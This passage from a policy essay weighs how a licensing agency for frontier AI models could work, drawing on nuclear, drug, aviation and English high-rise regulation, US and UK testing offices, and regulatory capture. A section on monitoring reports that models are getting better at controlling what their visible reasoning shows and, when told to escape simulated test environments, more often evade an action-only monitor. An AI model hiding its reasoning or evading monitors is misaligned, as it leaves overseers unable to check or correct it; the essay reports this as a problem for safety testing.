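Those percentages count only applications that reached a decision. *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (Smoke Control Association, 2026) reports that in an earlier period, from February to the start of May, the regulator approved 71% of the 323 applications it decided, but another 298 were invalid or withdrawn. So about 37% of the applications that left the queue were approved. Applicants have probably learned a lot since then about what passes. The regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster.

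The queue for new buildings has also grown over the year, to 183 applications covering 39,843 homes, partly because developers rushed to apply before a new levy took effect on October 1.

Another is that the regulator's experts spend much of their time on refurbishments inside existing buildings. These made up more than half of its decisions in the latest period, and another 1,116 were waiting. The median decision on a refurbishment took 30 weeks, ten weeks longer than for a new tower. Parliament was worried about a disaster like Grenfell, but the rule it wrote for when approval is needed also covers a great deal of routine work.

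Nobody has yet measured whether the regime makes residents safer. Three years after it began, no new building that passed gateway 2 has reached the final assessment at gateway 3.

### What separated the quick regimes from the slow ones

| | Reactors | Medicines | Aircraft | Tall buildings in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Building or operating a commercial reactor | Selling a new drug | A new design or major change | New residential towers and much of the work on existing ones |
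| Who decides | The NRC | The FDA | The FAA, relying heavily on manufacturers' employees | The regulator, with help from private engineers |
| Deadline | 18 months under the 2025 order | Six or ten months, for 90% of applications | None for the agency | 12 weeks for a new building |
| If officials are late | The reactor waits; the agency can't charge above its fee cap | The drug waits; the agency puts its fee income at risk | The aircraft waits | The building waits; the developer can ask a minister to decide |
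| Do officials answer for delay? | Increasingly, to the president and Congress | Yes, when Congress renews the fees | Informally, under pressure from manufacturers | To ministers, who want more homes |

In all four regimes, the product can't go ahead until officials approve it, so each is a true license. The FDA became faster without ever treating silence as approval. Supporters of AI licensing therefore don't need to choose between an endless wait and a rule that allows a dangerous model to be released because officials were too busy to review it.

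The FDA met a deadline that no law enforces, while England's building regulator missed one written into law by more than seven months. The FDA had money for reviewers and a reason to fear losing it. England's deadline took effect before the regulator had a system that could meet it, and the regulator improved only after it changed how it handled applications.

The way an agency charges also affects how long reviews take. A flat fee, like the FDA's, gives officials no reason to prolong a review, whereas the NRC charges by the hour, so applicants pay more when it is slow. Vague standards for tall buildings delayed everyone, because officials spent months on applications that were never going to pass. Requiring approval for minor work added to the delays by filling the queue. The FDA handled a mixed caseload better by sorting drugs into two queues with different deadlines.

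The comparison covers only four regimes, which differ in almost every other way, so it can't prove which feature caused the results. Delegation shows the clearest trade-off, because it made approvals faster but had drawbacks.

### How closely each case resembles AI

Reactors resemble frontier models in that a handful of companies build them at enormous cost, and people fear a rare disaster more than everyday harm. But some of the cost of nuclear regulation came from inspections and new requirements that disrupted work on half-built plants. An AI developer can often change a model's safeguards after training without starting again, so a late rule would usually cost it less than a reactor builder. The comparison fits better if a new rule forces a company to abandon a training run already under way.

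Medicines offer the best evidence on fees and deadlines. They are a weaker guide to the review itself, because a trial can measure a drug's effects on thousands of patients before the drug goes on sale.

The relationship between aviation regulators and manufacturers is probably the closest parallel to that between a regulator and an AI lab. Aircraft are complicated and depend on software, and the manufacturer knows far more about them than the government does. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, became more dangerous during development while its official description stayed the same. AI developers change their models much more often than Boeing changes its planes. Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes, which an AI regulator can't count on being able to do.

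Of the four cases, tall buildings are the least like AI as a product, but a new AI licensing agency would have much in common with England's high-rise regulator in 2023. It would open after a scare, with few experienced staff, untested standards, and applicants who didn't know what a good application looked like. England took about three years to reach a 95% approval rate for new towers, and approvals still take 20 weeks. If a frontier model lasts 10 to 15 months, as Chilson says, an AI agency that learned at the same pace would still be working out its procedures two or three generations of models later.

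## Whether governments can review AI models quickly and competently

An AI licensing agency could avoid a start as slow as England's if it opened with staff who already knew how to test models. People who want both faster building and more capable government could share that aim, if a government can do the work. CAISI, the US testing center, has about 30 people and lost two directors within four months in 2026.

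### Why agencies struggle with technical work

The pro-building movement takes much of its thinking on government competence from Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America and helped start the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the Obama White House. Her book *Recoding America* (2023) argues that most governments fail at carrying out policy, which they treat as a detail for somebody else to handle later.

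Hiring is a large part of the problem. Federal personnel staff often screen applicants for a technical job without help from anyone who does that job. They match résumés against the wording of the job advertisement and rely on applicants' ratings of their own skills, so people who call themselves experts at everything tend to get through. Pahlka describes how Jack Cable, a teenager who had won an Air Force hacking contest, applied to a Pentagon technology team and failed the résumé screen. Pay makes hiring harder still, because the general federal scale stops a little under $200,000 a year and frontier labs offer experienced researchers several times that.

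Procedures also become more rigid as they pass down through an agency. A 1996 law told agencies to plan their technology purchases better. Officials turned the law into guidance, other officials turned the guidance into standards, and engineers writing new ground software for GPS satellites included a component that made the system work worse because they wrongly believed the law required it. Pahlka argues that this happens because civil servants rarely get into trouble for following a pointless rule but can easily get into trouble for skipping one.

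Some of Trump's allies have reached a similar view about AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the federal government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to anticipate trends such as rising energy demand, and recommends that Congress spend more on the problem.

### Three testing offices

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

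| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | More than three times as many | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Yearly budget | $10–15 million | Roughly $80–90 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Pay for technical staff | Up to a little under $200,000 on the general federal scale | Up to about £145,000 in job advertisements | The Commission's ordinary scales |
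| Can demand access to a model | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can stop a release | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The European office has the strongest powers but not the most testers. Many of its staff work on other tasks, such as research funding and advising companies, and in 2025 it offered outside experts about €9 million in contracts to help assess models. The British institute has the money and staff but relies on companies to cooperate. CAISI lacks both the money and the powers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, as Mark and Scher point out, can write voluntary standards but can't enforce them. They think that under recent Supreme Court decisions, Congress would have to give an agency clear authority before the agency could license models.

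CAISI's budget is tiny compared with the sales its reviews might delay. By the earlier estimate, a 30-day wait would hold back $570 million of Anthropic's sales, or $19 million a day, which is more than CAISI spends in a year. Much of that money would be delayed rather than lost, but a budget several times larger would still be cheap if it shortened reviews by a few days. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would raise CAISI's funding only to $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped lawmakers from going higher.

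The center has still done a fair amount of testing. It checks whether models can hack or help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to CyberScoop. A May 2026 notice, which the government later deleted, said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (AI Law Wiki, 2026). The British institute had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI's testing may be weaker, or CAISI may simply report its findings privately.

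Both offices can produce a first answer within weeks. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment the same month. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to Khanna's (2026) letter to the Commerce Department. The government reportedly cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model 12 days after its limited preview. But the Kimi assessment was explicitly preliminary, and officials had heard about GPT-5.6 before the preview, so neither case shows how long a thorough review takes.

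Private auditors couldn't take over all of this work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

CAISI was in trouble before anyone proposed giving it a gatekeeping role. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that in October 2025, during a government shutdown, the administration fired employees across NIST and other Commerce Department bodies before a judge temporarily blocked the firings.

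In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing new-hire paperwork. Khanna, citing the Washington Post, says the administration ousted Burns four days into the job. Transformer says the White House stepped in, partly out of dislike for Anthropic. The accounts agree that Burns was gone within days and that Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him.

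On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later the notice disappeared from its website. The White House had asked for the notice's removal because it would conflict with a planned executive order, according to Gold's CNN article *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

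Dean Ball wrote in June that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a "stop-work order" for much of the crisis over Mythos, but news reports describe a narrower restriction. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's June order, but expected it to keep testing models and working with other agencies. CNN's sources said the center was also barred from meeting with other agencies. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that testing and research had continued. The July report on Kimi K3 suggests that the ban on publishing had exceptions.

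CAISI could apparently still test models, but it had lost much of its influence. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model off the market, and Transformer says their findings had little effect on the decision. The Brennan Center writes that the June order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up classified tests. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

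Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish again where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Then Fall resigned in July. NIST's director took over temporarily, and the department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In November the center still had no permanent head. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

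ABC News reports that some people think being closer to the president will bring the center more money and attention, while others fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Both outcomes seem plausible to outsiders, who can no longer read most of the center's findings.

Pahlka's account explains only part of this. Low pay and slow hiring help keep CAISI small, but the department did find a well-qualified director, and political appointees removed him within a week. Looser personnel rules would have made it easier for them to remove him. In 2026, the president's staff held much of the discretion that people who want more of it for officials usually picture career experts using.

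### Models that are harder to monitor

Reviewing models also gets harder each year. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and testers read it to learn why a model did something. If a model refuses to help with a virus, its reasoning might show that it recognized the danger, or only that it suspected a test.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading models' visible reasoning.

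The institute told these models to escape, so the results show more about what they can do than about what they would do on their own. The ability alone is still a problem for a licensing agency, because it makes a clean transcript weaker evidence of safety than it was a year earlier. The agency can therefore learn less from a 30-day review unless it gets more staff, better methods or deeper access to the model. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge are less affected, because testers can check whether an attack works without knowing how the model arrived at it.

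### How much procedure a license needs

Critics of the unofficial American system want more rules around it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to attach clear requirements, mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and perhaps a congressional right to overrule its decisions. Without these safeguards, he writes, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

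Those are the kinds of safeguards that slowed down power lines, and they could slow down an AI agency too.

Mark and Scher add up the steps an agency normally takes to issue a major rule. The White House budget office can review the draft for up to 90 days, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can review the final version for another 90. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer comments, and the comment period alone can last 180 days for a complicated rule. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a separate process before an agency can ask ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say this process takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 when the budget office's last review is included. They want Congress to exempt AI regulators from these requirements.

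However, nearly all of this time goes into writing rules. American law treats a decision on one company's license separately from rulemaking and doesn't require a public comment period for it. An agency that had already written its standards could therefore rule on a model in 30 days under existing law. It would face the long delays again whenever it wanted to change those standards, which would be often with AI models.

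A narrow exemption from the public comment period could deal with that. Agencies may already skip this step for "good cause", and Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government audit which found that agencies issued a third of federal rules without advance notice. A court upheld aviation officials' use of the exception for a 2003 rule that took licenses away from pilots who posed a security risk. But another judge blocked the COVID-19 mask mandate on planes and trains partly because health officials had misused the exception. Congress could remove this legal uncertainty by letting new testing standards take effect at once, with public comment afterwards, and having them expire after a year unless the agency had answered the comments.

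Exempting the agency from court review as well would be a mistake. Judges normally strike down decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", meaning that the agency ignored the evidence or can't explain its decision. That test forces officials to give reasons, and export controls are mostly exempt from it. A license without court review might also be easier to challenge under the First Amendment. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it lacked a short deadline and prompt court review. Nobody knows whether courts would treat an AI model like a film, but a legislature that wanted its license to survive would include both safeguards.

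The tools that Conner asks for would affect review times differently. Published criteria would probably save time, since English builders lost time without them. Removing secrets before disclosure takes a few days' work. Lawsuits can take years, but Congress could limit them, as it has for builders.

### A sample license

A license to release a frontier model could borrow the permitting act's main tools. The numbers here are only illustrative:

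1. Only the largest developers need a license, and only for a new frontier model. They give notice of ordinary updates.
2. The agency may refuse a model only if it could seriously help someone make a mass-casualty weapon, break into critical infrastructure or escape its developer's control, and its safeguards don't prevent this. These grounds are public, but the test questions are secret.
3. The agency has three days to reject an incomplete application and 30 days to decide on a complete one. It can take 15 more days once, if it explains why in writing.
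4. If the agency is late, the model waits, but the developer can ask a federal appeals court to order a decision within ten days.
5. A developer has 14 days to appeal a refusal, and the court has 30 days to rule. Outsiders can challenge the agency's standards in court but not a single approval.
6. The agency can't revoke a license over facts it already knew. On new evidence it can suspend a model for 14 days, and needs a judge's agreement to go on longer.

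An ordinary application would take a month. A contested refusal that used every extension would take 89 days, or between a fifth and a third of the 10 to 15 months that Chilson says a model lasts. That delay would matter, but a developer would know the longest possible wait before it started training.

The deadline suits AI fairly well, because developers can give officials early access while they finish their own tests. But it fails if the agency is too small. If a review takes ten people a month, the 16 models a year that Kumar and Manning's moving threshold might cover would occupy 13 people full time, nearly half of CAISI. If four labs applied in the same month, the agency would need 40 people. It would probably refuse models it hadn't finished testing, so the deadline would produce quick answers of little value. An agency with the British institute's staff could handle all four reviews.

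Limiting the grounds for refusal would stop officials from blocking a model because its answers annoyed the president. This approach works best for weapons and hacking, where testers can see a result, and worst for models escaping control, where visible reasoning matters most and is becoming less reliable. A fixed list of grounds would also miss any danger that nobody had thought of. Congress could let the agency add a ground for one year in an emergency, but many permits became burdensome because officials could lengthen the list.

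Appeals are a harder problem. Under the permitting act, a flawed approval stays in force while the agency corrects its study. That is tolerable for a power line because officials can often repair the damage or pay for it, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back. Regulators could deal with this by approving access over the internet first and release of the weights several months later. A mistake about a hosted model is partly reversible because the developer can turn the model off, as Anthropic did for all users of Fable 5 in June. The months of hosted use would also show how well the model's safeguards held up.

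The sample would not let anyone outside the company sue over a bad approval, and that may be its weakest point. The people with the most to lose from a dangerous model would have to rely on the agency's honesty. Letting them sue would give opponents back the leverage that builders complain about, so an inspector general who reviewed approvals afterwards might be a better check. The review would come too late for the model in question but could improve the next decision.

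### New evidence after approval

Protecting a permit from being revoked is the hardest of these tools to carry over from power lines to AI models. A finished power line rarely becomes more dangerous, but a model can if users find ways around its safeguards, connect it to new tools or discover abilities that the testers missed. If Congress permanently fixed the terms of a model's license, as Bookbinder says the September permitting bill did for federal permits, the government would have to let the model stay on sale even after someone showed that it could design a virus.

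Under federal law, an agency must warn most license holders in writing and give them a chance to fix the problem before taking a license away, unless the violation was willful or public health or safety requires faster action. Officials could claim that safety exception for frontier models nearly every time. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to spell out what a lab is entitled to and when that right begins, since the Constitution protects a company more strongly once it has a right to something. In the sample, that right would begin with approval and last until new evidence appeared.

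Officials and developers would still argue over what counts as new. Commerce pulled Fable and Mythos because it worried that people could get around their safeguards, CNN reports, and Anthropic replied that the action was overblown and not based on technical facts. If both models had held the sample license, Commerce could have suspended them on June 12 but would have had to show a judge its evidence and get the judge's agreement by June 26. That requirement would have mattered more than the time saved, since the models came back on July 1 and the suspension might have been only five days shorter.

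The judge would probably rely on the agency's own testers to interpret it. If those testers answered to the White House, a president who wanted to punish a company could pressure them before the hearing. The license would therefore also need a term requiring the testers to send their findings directly to the court, without edits by political appointees.

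## Whether licensing would serve large companies or officials instead of the public

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve a narrow interest instead of the public, as when a president pressures a regulator's testers to punish a company. Economists usually apply the term to large companies that turn rules against smaller competitors. AI licensing could also come to serve the officials who grant licenses, or organized outsiders who learn to use the process, as homeowners have with building permits. A safeguard against capture by one of these groups can make capture by another easier.

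### A $10 million cost for small and large companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often use political influence to obtain rules that keep newcomers out. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, adds that compliance costs burden small companies the most.

Suppose a license costs every developer $10 million a year in staff, testing and lawyers, and that each company would otherwise keep 20% of its revenue as profit:

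| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 50% |
| $500 million | 2% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The smallest company, with $100 million in revenue, loses half its profit, while the largest loses only a small share. Most frontier AI proposals therefore exempt small companies, often those with less than $500 million in revenue. The exemption spares the smallest company but creates a jump in costs at the threshold. A company with $499 million in revenue would make about $100 million in profit, but after crossing the threshold it would need $549 million in revenue to make the same profit.

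*Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, argues that such a jump gives startups a reason to stay small. That incentive seems unlikely to stop a frontier lab from growing. A lab growing as fast as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 would cover the $50 million gap in less than a month.

The exemption does less for a well-funded new lab trying to catch the leaders. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes to cover developers of large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, even if they have little revenue. The $10 million would be 1% of a $1 billion budget, but waiting could cost much more. A lab with that budget spends about $83 million a month, and if its first model is delayed in review, it has nothing to sell, while an established company can keep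 selling its previous model.

A license for frontier models would probably protect incumbents more by delaying new labs than by burdening them with paperwork. Exempting small companies would spare new labs the delay, but it would also exempt a lab that could build a dangerous model. A firm deadline for the agency's review would help new labs more, especially if the agency reviewed a developer's first model before other companies' upgrades.

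### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how a rule can favor large companies without anyone intending it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and hosting. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The average site cut its advertising vendors from 4.35 to 3.29, according to MediaPost's *Fruit of GDPR less vendor competition*, while the use of hosting vendors fell by about 10%.

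Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg suggest that large vendors have more resources for compliance, and that websites may also prefer them because their products are better. In either case, customers dropped the small vendors. The same could happen in AI even if small labs were exempt from licensing, because a bank might feel safer with a licensed model than with one from an exempt lab.

An earlier version of the paper found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Licensing involves close scrutiny of every applicant, so the advertising result may be the better guide to its effects. But GDPR applies to companies of nearly every size, while a frontier license would apply to about five large ones, so the study is stronger evidence against a broad AI law than against a narrow license.

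### Altman's license and Sacks's accusation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted tests before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Americans for Prosperity called this a "regulatory moat", since OpenAI already had billions of dollars in backing and could easily afford to comply.

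Two years later Altman told senators that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. OpenAI's 2026 position is between these positions. It supports a mandatory government test that can't block a release, and its June blueprint says a federal framework should avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, so OpenAI wouldn't have to deal with several regulators.

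Altman called for licensing in 2023 but stopped while OpenAI was still one of the few companies that licensing could have protected from competitors. This is weak evidence about his original motives, but it makes a sustained plan to capture the regulator less plausible.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing".

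Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He points out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and says that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. He adds that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. But startups dispute that such exemptions shield them, according to Lawfare.

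SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture. Anthropic had already published a safety plan, so the law may have burdened it less than it burdened rivals without one. But writing a safety plan is much easier for a rival than training a frontier model.

In August 2026, after an investor criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote on X that the company tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks, who had left his White House role, then made a better argument than his first, saying that a "DMV for AI", named after the US offices that issue driver's licenses, would create long queues of models and handicap the country against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports the exchange and answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they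 face plenty of rules. The comparison is generous to licensing, because far more people can afford to open a restaurant than to develop a frontier model.

Anthropic now goes further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments should have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The company published it on about June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulator, the forced withdrawal suggests it had made little progress.

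### Anthropic's fight with the Defense Department

Officials can use a license for their own ends too, because a company that needs their consent has a reason to please them. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that an agency might begin by asking for guardrails against hacking and end by asking a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Conservatives had the same fear under President Biden. In 2023 Americans for Prosperity asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a license for its chatbot.

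Something similar happened in broadcasting in July 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission approved the sale of CBS's parent company after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how the Trump administration has treated an AI company that refused a demand, though the dispute was about government purchasing, not permission to release models. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk",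 and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Claude. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government first punished Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The government gave security reasons for blacklisting Anthropic. Its lawyers told a California court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, so it has to trust the supplier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that another government lawyer, in Washington, said there was a real prospect of Anthropic drawing "new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that doesn't trust a company can simply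 stop buying from it.

The two courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The department had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk, which she found inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

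On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

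A department can have a real security concern and still use it to make an example of a critic, so the two rulings may conflict less than they seem to. For licensing, the worry is how much judges may defer to officials who cite national security. Anthropic could sell to other customers while it fought in court, but a developer that was denied a license could not sell that model to anyone.

### Motives nobody can check

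The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during this dispute, so many people suspected revenge. But according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials said they had asked Anthropic to pause the release without success, and that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses. A report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently triggered the order. Transformer couldn't tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

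Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that their treatment of Anthropic wasn't revenge. But OpenAI could serve selected customers during its 12-day preview, while Anthropic had to turn its models off for everyone. The difference might reflect favoritism, or only that OpenAI agreed to wait and Anthropic didn't. Without published standards, outsiders can't tell which, and an honest official has no good way to show that the decision was fair.

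The preview also raised the problem of who chooses the early users. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" and shared their participation with the government. Its statement doesn't say that officials chose them, but no public information rules it out. The Center for American Progress worries about early access for one political party, and about a president who holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. Officials might also favor one security company over another, since twelve days of exclusive access to a better model for finding software flaws could help it take the other's customers.

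Giving some organizations early access is reasonable because they can fix their software before attackers get the model. Naming them immediately might also make them targets. But the government could publish its selection rules in advance and the organizations' names after the full release.

Secret testing causes a similar problem. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*, argues that classified testing is more likely than open testing by a civilian agency to turn into a licensing system. OpenAI wants CAISI, not the National Security Agency, to oversee frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

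A company that depends on officials' goodwill is also an unreliable source on how they behave. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had pulled Anthropic's models three months earlier, was interviewing him on stage. Altman may have meant it, but he could hardly have criticized the review.

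### Homeowners, unions and rivals

In abundance supporters' account of capture, a permit meant to protect the public can end up protecting existing homeowners, even if no one bribes an official or breaks a rule. Suppose homeowners fear that a new apartment building will take 2% off the value of their $600,000 houses. Each stands to lose $12,000, which is reason enough to spend an evening at a hearing. The building might lower rents across the city by a dollar or two a month, and few tenants would give up an evening for that.

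Frontier models have no neighbors in this sense, but a developer's competitors could profit from delaying its license. By the earlier estimate, a 30-day wait could hold back $570 million of Anthropic's sales. A competitor that picked up a tenth of that would gain $57 million, enough to pay for a lot of legal work. Publishers might ask the agency to refuse models trained on their articles without payment, and unions might ask it to protect jobs first. Senator Sanders's moratorium bill already links approval of AI products to jobs and local consent.

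Some of these groups have good claims, which courts and legislatures can settle under copyright and labor law. If a safety agency had to settle them too, each group could delay a model until the developer paid, much as California unions use environmental lawsuits to bargain with builders.

Interest groups' access to the licensing process would depend on what the license covers and who can take part. If the agency could refuse a model only because it might cause a catastrophe, a publisher would have no grounds to object, but nearly everyone would if the license had to serve "the public interest." Rivals are harder to keep out because they can always say that a competitor's safeguards are weak, and sometimes they will be right. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic but also develops its own models, though nothing suggests that it wanted Fable 5 withdrawn. A regulator needs reports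 of weak safeguards, but it should test each claim itself and tell the developer where the claim came from.

Limiting a review to the agency and the developer also has a drawback, because other people will find it harder to notice if one captures the other. The activists of the 1960s and 1970s wanted hearings and lawsuits partly because they thought agencies were too close to the companies they regulated.

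### Who sets the standards without a license

Private companies also hold power when AI is unregulated. Gary Marcus, an industry critic who testified beside Altman in 2023, said big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us", according to Tech Policy Press' transcript of the hearing. The leading labs still decide most of what counts as safe enough to release. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, it chose which organizations could use the model before the government got involved.

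Amodei argues that AI itself concentrates economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. Chilson considers the market very competitive, since 11 developers reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so his figure is better evidence that followers catch up quickly than that many companies share the lead. The Center for American Progress counts only three American labs with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

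Without rules, incumbents benefit from writing their own safety standards and from their size, but followers are free to catch up, often by publishing weights that anyone can build on. A license that covered only the most advanced models might narrow the incumbents' advantage, because they would have to wait for approval while followers would not. If it also covered models a year behind those, it would slow the companies that keep the incumbents' prices down.

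Open weights are the hardest case because they increase competition the most and no regulator can recall them. Sacks says that AI is "too powerful to centralize". That is a fair argument against letting two or three companies control it, but a weaker response to the fear that people will use AI to engineer viruses, since wider access is what creates that danger.

### Safeguards that work against each other

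| Who might capture the license | Safeguards | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Size exemptions, a deadline, priority for a new developer's first model, auditors assigned at random | An exempt lab builds a dangerous model |
| Officials | Published standards, equal treatment of similar models, a court that must approve a refusal | Judges defer to claims about national security |
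| Rivals and other organized groups | Narrow grounds for refusal, no outside lawsuits over a single approval | Nobody challenges a bad approval |

Several of these limits come from Anthropic's framework. It suggests that an agency should act only on a fixed list of violations, treat equally capable models alike, and perhaps have to go to court before imposing a penalty. The list would include an independent evaluator's finding that a model poses a serious risk of catastrophe, but not an official's own opinion. In an emergency the agency could impose a restriction at once, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. A company that expects to be regulated has obvious reasons to want these limits, but they would also protect its competitors.

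Private auditors may depend on the labs for income, while government testers are easier for a president to pressure. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to labs at random, which would make the evaluators less dependent on the labs without putting them under White House control.

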